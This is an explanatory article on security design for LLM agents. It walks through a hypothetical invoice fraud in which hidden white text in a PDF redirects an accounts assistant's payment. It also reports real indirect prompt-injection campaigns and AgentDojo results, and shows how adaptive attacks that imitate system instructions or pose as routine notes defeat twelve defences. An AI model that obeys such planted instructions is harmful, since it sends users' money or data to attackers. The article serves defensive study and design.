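# Security by Design for LLM Agents: Identity, Access Control, Sandboxing and Prompt Defences

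## What an agent is and how text can misdirect it

An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly asks a large language model (LLM) what to do next and carries out the answer through tools. A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email, reads a file or books a bank transfer. Businesses connect agents to mailboxes, calendars, code and payment systems. The agent then reads text written by strangers while it has its owner's authority to act, so a sentence in a document can lead it to make a payment, delete a file or leak a contract.

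Engineers combine several measures to limit that harm. They train models to resist planted instructions, filter what reaches them, keep outsiders' text away from decisions, check each action before it runs, require cryptographic proof of which agent is calling, and restrict the authority that a user hands over. They also run agents in sandboxes, execution environments that restrict the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Security by design means building such limits into a system's architecture before it is deployed, rather than adding them after an attack.

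### The agent loop

Consider an accounts assistant at a mid-sized company. It has tools for reading suppliers' emails, looking up supplier records and scheduling bank payments. On an ordinary day it works like this:

1. An employee types a request: pay the invoices that arrived this morning.
2. The program assembles the context, which is the whole text that the model will receive. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the employee's request.
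3. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, in this case to open the newest email.
4. The program runs the function. The model has no connection of its own to the mailbox or the bank. It produces text, and the program acts on that text.
5. The program adds the result, meaning the email and the text of the attached invoice, to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.
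6. The cycle repeats. The model calls for the supplier's record, then for a payment, and stops when it produces a closing message to the employee instead of another tool call.

Some jobs take many turns of this loop. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents under attack, includes tasks that need up to 18 tool calls in a row. Each result joins the context and can influence every later call.

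### Instructions and data in one stream

By the fifth step the context contains text from three parties: the developer, the employee and the supplier. Only the first two are entitled to direct the assistant, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text it processes. Developers label the parts by origin and train models to follow the labels, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

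Ordinary computers have a related weakness, because most follow the von Neumann design, in which a program's code and data share one memory. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) identifies this sharing as a root cause of software vulnerabilities, since it can let programs alter themselves or one another. In a buffer overflow, for instance, an attacker supplies more input than a program has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the processor does next. The paper argues that agents blur the distinction between code and data further because text drives their planning.

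Prompt injection lacks the fix that works for SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If a visitor types a fragment of a command into the name field, the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never become a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that language models offer no such separation. Inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", a prediction from all the text so far. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. Even if a model ignored nearly every planted instruction, there could still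 be no guarantee that it would ignore the next one.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, for example a customer who tells a support bot that it is in maintenance mode and should reveal its configuration. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else.

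Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had mostly assumed that a model's attacker was also its user, but the paper showed that a web page could carry the attack. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page on screen, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when the person browsing could not see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text with executing arbitrary code. They also listed ways to deliver the attack, none of which required access to the model or much technical skill: pages that attackers push up the search rankings, emails, snippets that users copy and paste without reading closely, and a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

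Models have improved greatly since 2023, but the mechanism still works. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF file and asked for worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the rendered page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants solved it, although according to Howard they recognised that something about the document was odd. The extra problem was harmless, and the assistants might well have been more resistant to an instruction to move money. But the experiment shows that a document can add to an agent's task without the user noticing.

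### The invoice attack

Suppose one of the morning's emails includes an invoice for £4,200 from a printing firm that the company really uses. The firm's record lists a bank account ending in 3391. Below the total, in one-point white type, the PDF also states that the firm has changed banks, that this invoice is payable to an account ending in 7720, and that the assistant need not mention the change.

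The employee's request is honest and the first tool call is correct. The email tool extracts all the text in the PDF, visible or not, and the program adds it to the context. The model looks up the supplier and receives the account ending in 3391. It now has two account numbers and a plausible reason to use the newer one. If it does, the next tool call schedules a £4,200 payment to the account ending in 7720. The program runs the call, the bank accepts the payment, and the closing message reports that the assistant has paid the invoice.

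Criminals already try similar attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings by the security company Barracuda, including an invoice email with hidden text that told a summarising assistant to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. The target was an employee who would trust the summary. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays an October 2026 account by Sublime Security, which sells email protection, of a fraud aimed at email agents, using invoices for around $88,000. Invisible characters in the message spelled out an instruction to forward it, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never surfaced the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised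 reporting it. None of these outcomes involved forwarding the message, so the case is better evidence of intent than of success. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The fraud against the accounts assistant has to survive every stage of the loop, and defenders can interrupt it at any of them.

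| Stage | What the attack needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Hidden text survives extraction from the PDF | Removing invisible characters and hidden elements |
| The model processes the context | The model treats part of the invoice as an instruction | Training, labelling of outside text, detection of planted instructions |
| The model's output fixes the payee | An account number from the invoice can fill the payment field | A program structure that takes account numbers only from the supplier record |
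| The program receives the tool call | Nothing compares the call with the company's rules | A policy gateway, a component outside the model that allows, denies or refers to a person each tool call |
| The payment tool contacts the bank | The assistant's credential, the data that proves its permission, covers any payee | A credential that covers only accounts on file |
| The payment waits for its date | Nobody looks at it | Approval by a person who can see that the account has changed |

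Cleaning the text and training the model both aim to stop the model from being misled, while the later measures can work even after it has been. David C emphasises the later measures, recommending safeguards that involve no language model and limit what the system can do. Barracuda's advice, as Mascellino reports it, includes both kinds of measure, from stripping hidden elements to requiring human approval for payments and supplier changes, and the company does not expect any single control to stop every variation. A sandbox would help little in this case, because the money leaves by the route the assistant is supposed to use.

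### The confused deputy

In this example, the attacker reaches the bank only through the assistant, which has permission to access it. Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, succeeds because the request really comes from the assistant. Authorisation, which decides whether that party may do what it requests, also succeeds if the only rule is that the assistant may schedule payments.

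Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Attackers trick it into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company, ran a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

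Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own licence to write in the directory and the permissions of whoever ran it, but it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having a right to that file.

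The accounts assistant has a worse form of the same problem. Its calls to the payment tool carry the company's authority whether an employee's request or a line in an invoice prompted them. A programmer could find each place where Hardy's compiler opened a file and decide whose authority should apply, but a model's output has no equivalent place to make that decision. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises against using one in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

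### What the attacker controls, and errors without one

A claim that a defence works means little until its author states what the attacker can do. In the invoice case, the attacker can send any number of emails, write anything in them and their attachments, and see whether money arrives. They can learn which model and tools the company uses, and perhaps which defences. If they design an attack using knowledge of the defences, it is called an adaptive attack. They cannot edit the system prompt, the employee's request, the supplier database or the program's code.

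A malicious email can come from a sender that filters trust. Barracuda's sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by reputation. The attacker does not need inside information either. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the wording of an attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and found that it succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it used no names and in 47.7% when it named both the user and the model correctly. A wrong name cut the rate to about 23%.

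Zhang and colleagues assume a somewhat stronger adversary, who controls outside services or tools that the agent calls. In their example, a flight-search tool returns a note with an instruction for a travel agent program to authorise a $500 payment. They assume that the user and the user's requests are benign and that the defender controls the agent's design. In both versions, tool results count as untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written or altered.

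An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. The printing firm might send a reminder with a second copy of its invoice, and the assistant might pay both. A supplier record might lack an account number, and the assistant might use one from an old email. Filters for hostile text don't prevent these mistakes because the text isn't hostile. A rule that blocks duplicate payments, or payments to accounts not on file, works whatever the cause of the mistake.

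### Four design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for protection mechanisms that can help limit such damage. It started from the premise that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, but that good principles could make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of the eight recur often in work on agents.

Least privilege means granting a program only the rights its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it first as a limit on the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle covers the duplicate invoice as well as the fraudulent one. The assistant doesn't need the payment tool while it is summarising the morning's post, and it doesn't need to be able to pay anyone else while it is paying the printing firm.

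Complete mediation means checking every access, with no way around the check. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that apply to agents. The system must reliably identify the source of each request, and designers should be wary of reusing earlier approvals, because permissions change. Mediation is incomplete if the policy gateway checks single payments but not batches, or if the assistant can reach the bank through a general-purpose script.

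Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. Staff who see an approval box forty times a morning, showing only a function name and a string of digits, will learn to click yes. If the box appears only when a supplier's account number differs from the record, and shows both numbers, an accounts clerk can judge whether to approve. Zhang and colleagues add that people tend to reject or switch off mechanisms that burden them too much.

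Defence in depth, which came later than the 1975 list, means using several different defences so that the failure of one is not enough for an attack to succeed. The differences matter as much as the number. Two detectors that both miss white text give little more protection than one, whereas a detector and a restriction on payees fail for unrelated reasons.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a closer look but may still be sound. Zhang and colleagues argue that agent developers should adopt these ideas deliberately. They observed in 2025 that standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, dealt mainly with authentication, transport and authorisation, and less with agents that blindly follow instructions.

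### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Much of the experimental work on whether defences help uses AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces, each with working tools, invented data and a suite of tasks. Each suite contains user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. AgentDojo pairs each user task with each injection task in the same suite, which produced 629 security cases in the first version.

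| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Cases | An attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
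| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or a file. The agent then runs its normal loop. Afterwards, fixed functions check the simulated environment to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected the common alternative of using another language model as the judge, because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

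These checks produce three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A defence has to do well on all three, because an agent that refuses every request would prevent every attack from succeeding but would complete none of the user's tasks.

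A low attack success rate can reflect incompetence as well as resistance. In the 2024 experiments, the more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. Partial success also counts as failure. One travel injection asked the agent to book the expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. Its recorded success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two.

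The 2024 models are long out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers on all four suites.

The banking suite is the closest match to the accounts assistant because one of its user tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file. In 17% of the original AgentDojo cases, the tools the agent needs for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of the fraudulent invoice, since removing the assistant's ability to schedule payments would also stop it from paying the printing firm.

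## Defences inside the model and filters around it

The accounts assistant has to keep its payment tool, so its developers will probably first try to stop the model from acting on the invoice's hidden line. They can change the prompt, choose a model trained to resist planted instructions, or add a second model that screens incoming text. These defences are easy to adopt because they don't change the tools or the bank connection. But they all rely on a neural network to interpret text correctly, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the network makes a mistake.

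### Marking and repeating trusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts delimiter tokens around text the developer trusts and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Some versions instead mark the untrusted text and warn the model not to obey anything inside the markers. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the real task comes last in the context. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces both techniques to the idea that injections work by distracting the model from what the user wanted.

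For the accounts assistant, spotlighting would mark the employee's request, and sandwiching would repeat "pay the invoices that arrived this morning" below the text of the PDF. Either might stop a crude injection that tells the model to drop its task and email the supplier list to a stranger. The fraudulent invoice is harder to stop because its hidden line doesn't conflict with the request; it only adds an account number, which the employee never mentioned. Reminding the model to pay the invoices doesn't help it determine which of the two account numbers is right.

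### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's input by priority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool results. Developers train the model on conversations in which these levels conflict and reward answers that follow the higher level. Training stores the ranking in the model's weights, so it can apply even when the prompt does not mention prompt injection.

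A score for "instruction hierarchy" may not cover every kind of prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, uses the term only for direct prompt injection. It reports indirect injection, which includes the fraudulent invoice, as a separate category.

An instruction hierarchy helps the accounts assistant most when the system prompt contains a relevant rule. If the developer has written that payments go only to the account in the supplier record, the invoice contradicts a higher-ranking instruction, and a well-trained model should use the account on record, which ends in 3391. Without that rule, there may be no conflict between instructions. Invoices legitimately state amounts, due dates and account numbers, and the assistant has to use some of this information. Training a model never to take orders from tool results does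 not settle whether a change of bank account is an order or a fact.

### Training on injected examples

Developers can also train a model on many attacks so that it learns to carry on with its task. StruQ (structured queries) separates each input into an instruction and data, and its developers fine-tuned existing models on examples with instructions planted in the data. Meta SecAlign is meant to do the same for agents that use tools. For the accounts assistant, a training example could pair an otherwise ordinary invoice containing a planted order to send the money elsewhere with the correct output, a payment to the account on file.

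The method works only as far as resistance to the training examples carries over to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it carries over far, because image classifiers trained on a fixed set of images altered to cause errors soon failed on new alterations. Classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when an attacker kept searching for new errors during training, and even then only to the kinds of alteration the attacker used.

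### Classifiers and hidden tests

A detector is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can screen the main model's input or output, and the program replaces anything it flags with a standard refusal. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are versions of BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary product with the same purpose.

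A detector that screens the accounts assistant's input could read the fraudulent line even though it is in white type. But real suppliers also change banks and write to say so. A detection threshold low enough to catch the fraud would also flag genuine notices, causing false denials, which are legitimate actions that a defence blocks. A detector on the output side would receive a £4,200 payment to a printing firm, which would look normal unless the detector could also check the supplier's record.

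Data Sentinel relies on a secret instead. It asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably redirected it, and Data Sentinel flags the text as unsafe. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results instead of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as a sign that the tool results contain an injected instruction. MELON would probably miss the invoice fraud, because the employee's request prompts the payment and the hidden line only changes where the money goes. In the second run, the agent would be asked only for a summary and would have no payment to make.

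### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of attack texts, many of them older than the defence, so a good score may only mean that the list is out of date. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

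Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out a larger test. They released it in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. All their attacks followed one loop: propose a text, score how well it does against the defended system, select the best attempts, and use them to improve the next proposals. They ran the loop in four ways:

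- Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to find token substitutions that push its output towards the attacker's goal. The researchers consider it unreliable for language models and tried it on one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results. In each session the attacker had five rounds to improve a text, and it had 32 sessions for each example.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and asks a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write better variants. A second model grades each variant from 1 to 10.
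- Human attackers took part through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

To help the automated attackers, the researchers gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper on each defence, and gave the evolutionary search the detectors' confidence scores. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, however much computation it took.

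Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
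| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
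| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often. On the attacks included with AgentDojo, spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Successful attacks often resembled the fraudulent invoice. One that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Most attacks that beat the trained models imitated system-level instructions. Many of the texts that passed the detectors looked like routine office notes, with no sign of trying to override anything. A detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many harmless notes.

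The contest had 40 challenges, using ten models and five defences, and participants beat all of the challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a subset of challenges, evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

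These results show that the earlier tests were too weak, but they don't measure how likely an attack on a particular business is to succeed. The AgentDojo experiments used 80 cases from the Slack, Travel and Workspace suites and left out Banking, which the researchers considered less realistic for agents at the time. The StruQ attacker only had to make the model output a set phrase, which is easier than completing a fraud. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed.

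Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, whereas an attacker sending invoices to the accounts assistant sees only whether the money arrives. But the attacker can often practise in private, using a subscription to the same model and a copy of the same detector, and send the email only once the attack works in testing.

### Injection results for recent models

Developers have since trained their models against stronger attackers. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, generates attacks during the model's training, similar to the method that helped image classifiers. Companies also publish more of their results. Recent figures come from the Astra card and from reports on Anthropic's system cards by VentureBeat and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Others come from *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li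 presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Several tests use attacks or tools from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack.

| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, third-party content | GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, several kinds of agent task | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
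| Claude Opus 5, general test | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Injections in 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Gray Swan's adaptive tool, Shade | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated injections | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% | VentureBeat |
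| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 21 scenarios | Language models that adapt between rounds | 15 | 8.3%, 11.1% and 19.0% | Jain and colleagues |

OpenAI's 0.21% failure rate means the defender succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about one query in 27 to one in 476. On direct attacks, the defender succeeded 99.99% of the time. However, GPT-Red was used in both training and testing, so the results partly measure the defender's resistance to an attacker it was trained against.

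The Gray Swan attacks are a more independent check. Astra's rate on them was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is weaker in another way, because it reuses attacks from earlier contests instead of new ones designed for Astra. OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task that included a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

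The most striking result is Anthropic's report of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Two months after Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described similar or better performance on every injection test it reported. It also warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

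Results can vary more between settings than between models. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly in a graphical interface. An adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. Whether the attackers had improved or the model had become weaker, the earlier zero would have been a poor guide to the later result. Resistance to jailbreaks has also declined between versions. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, after noticing such a decline.

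Jain and colleagues had an attacking model review the defender's earlier responses and change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation. The accounts assistant may be in the same position as the defender if it handles each morning's emails without a record of the previous day's failed frauds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

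The averages in this benchmark hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but in one scenario attackers beat it 60% of the time, compared with 7% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The published transcripts work out to 15 per scenario for each model, so attackers succeeded nine times against Opus and once against each of the others. With so few attempts, the uncertainty ranges are wide, at 36–80% for Opus and 1–30% for the other two. The three models' rankings also changed considerably between scenarios. A company choosing a model for its accounts assistant would learn more from a test on invoices than from an overall score.

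### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, an attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces the chance over 300 attempts to 26%, but over 3,000 attempts it is 95% again.

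Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. In an earlier Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, a single very strong attack had a 4.7% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

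One likely reason for the gap is that the tests average over easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of tries in half the scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average success rate for one try is 1%, but after 300 tries the attacker has succeeded in only about half the scenarios. If a company's assistant is in the vulnerable half, an attacker who makes 300 tries is still almost certain to succeed.

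An attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed over repeated tries, since later tries are better than earlier ones. The results of Jain and colleagues are consistent with some learning but don't show that there was much. Fifteen independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would give a 14% chance of at least one success, so repetition alone could explain a large part of the rise they measured.

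### What a lower success rate is worth

Defenders can reasonably argue that an imperfect defence still helps, because a lower success rate means attackers need more attempts. Using the two GPT-Red rates as a rough guide, an attacker would need about 18 independent tries at the older rate to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and about 330 at the newer one. Sending 330 fraudulent invoices to one company would give its spam filter and staff many more chances to notice the attack than sending 18.

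The same is true of a fraud aimed at many companies. Suppose someone sends a £4,200 invoice to each of 1,000 businesses with similar assistants. At a success rate of 3.77% the expected takings are about £158,000, and at 0.21% they are about £8,800. At the lower rate, some criminals would no longer find the campaign worth the trouble.

Filters can contribute substantially to this reduction. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments and measured the share of attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards lowered the rate for three other Claude models from between 12.0% and 13.8% to between 1.9% and 2.4%. However, filters may help much less against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reported that safeguards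 for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface reduced the chance of a breach within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this reply. Their attacks got past every detector, even when they used several together, but they still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Many real attackers probably fit that description. For example, the hidden text that Barracuda found in invoice emails was a plain instruction of the kind detectors are trained on.

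They apply a stricter standard, under which a defence that a cluster of processors can overcome in a day is not secure in the sense that cryptography is. They deliberately left cost out of their experiments, so the results can't show how much each defence raises an attacker's costs. A day on a cluster might well cost more than a single £4,200 invoice would bring in. But the attacker could reuse a successful text against every company with the same assistant until somebody noticed, and would only have to send each one an email.

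The acceptable rate of successful attacks therefore depends on how much harm one can do. One failure in 476 queries may be tolerable for an assistant that only summarises the post for an employee who checks it. But the accounts assistant can send £4,200 to a stranger in a single call, and the company may not get it back.

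## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

For an action as risky as a bank payment, developers can assume that hidden text will sometimes mislead the model, and build the surrounding program so that a misled model still can't send the money. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim for systems in which untrusted content that an agent has read can't trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must not do damage later either, for example through a link that carries private data to an attacker. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with present language models, so each of their designs limits what the agent can do.

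The strict form of this goal has an older name in computer security. A system has noninterference if changing a protected input can't change the output that an observer sees. Taken literally, this would forbid an invoice from affecting a payment at all. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, adapt the idea to agents by naming the information that may pass through:

|P(bad | o) − P(bad | o₀)| ≤ ε, whenever L(o) = L(o₀)

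Here o is text that an attacker chose, o₀ is harmless text, L is the information that the policy permits the agent to use, and "bad" is the outcome to prevent. For the accounts assistant, the bad outcome is a payment to an account that isn't on file, and the permitted information might be the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. If ε is zero, the fraudulent invoice with its hidden line is no more likely to lead to a bad payment than an honest invoice that matches it on those three points.

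Delimiters and warnings in a prompt can't establish a value for ε, because the model still reads the hostile text and only testing can show how often the attack works. Removing the text, or rejecting the resulting call, gives a limit that depends much less on the model's behaviour.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

The action selector is the simplest of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The model matches a request to an entry in a fixed list of tool calls, and no result returns to the model. A customer-service bot of this kind can fetch a link to a customer's last order or point them to the password settings. Because the model can't read what the tools retrieve, the accounts assistant could open the invoice folder for the employee but couldn't work out what to pay.

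In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. Asked to send today's schedule to John Doe, it plans one calendar read and one email to John. Text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, although it can change the body of the email. The agent also can't adapt when a result calls for a step that wasn't in the plan.

Map-reduce gives each document to a separate, isolated model, which must answer in a narrow format such as yes or no. Another step then combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices, a malicious file can cause its model to count it as an invoice, but this gains the attacker nothing more than sending an invoice would. The file can't affect how the other models read the other files. However, narrow answers discard detail, and no isolated model sees two documents together, so none can detect that a supplier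 has billed twice.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content, and a privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing that content. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables and substitutes the real values when a tool call runs. The privileged model can therefore send an email to an address stored in a variable without seeing the address, but this also means it can't check whether the address looks wrong.

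Code-then-execute extends this arrangement by having the privileged model write a complete program, with loops and conditions, before anything reads the data. A program can handle more situations than a list of calls, but the model has to anticipate those situations and know the form of each tool's results in advance.

Context minimisation mainly defends against direct injection. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text designed to extract a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request before the model writes its reply. The reply may therefore miss legitimate details the customer mentioned. This pattern would not stop the fraudulent invoice, because the employee's request is honest.

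### CaMeL and the false account number

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual LLM split with a written program and records where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which work together as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
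2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from free text, the interpreter passes that text to the quarantined model, which returns structured fields such as a name and a number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and tracks which later values depend on it.
5. Before a tool call runs, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

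For the request to pay the morning's invoices, the privileged model might write this:

```
for email in get_new_emails():
    invoice = ask_quarantined("Extract supplier, amount, account", email)
    schedule_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The hidden white text can't add a call to this program. An instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect, because no line of the program sends email. But the fraudster doesn't need an extra call. The quarantined model reads the hidden text and returns the account ending in 7720, and the program, running exactly as written, schedules a £4,200 payment to that account.

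A fixed plan protects an agent's control flow, meaning which calls run and in what order, but not its data flow, meaning the values that go into those calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, describes a failure of this kind in a plain dual LLM agent. An injection makes the quarantined model copy a set of notes into a reply, which the fixed plan then sends.

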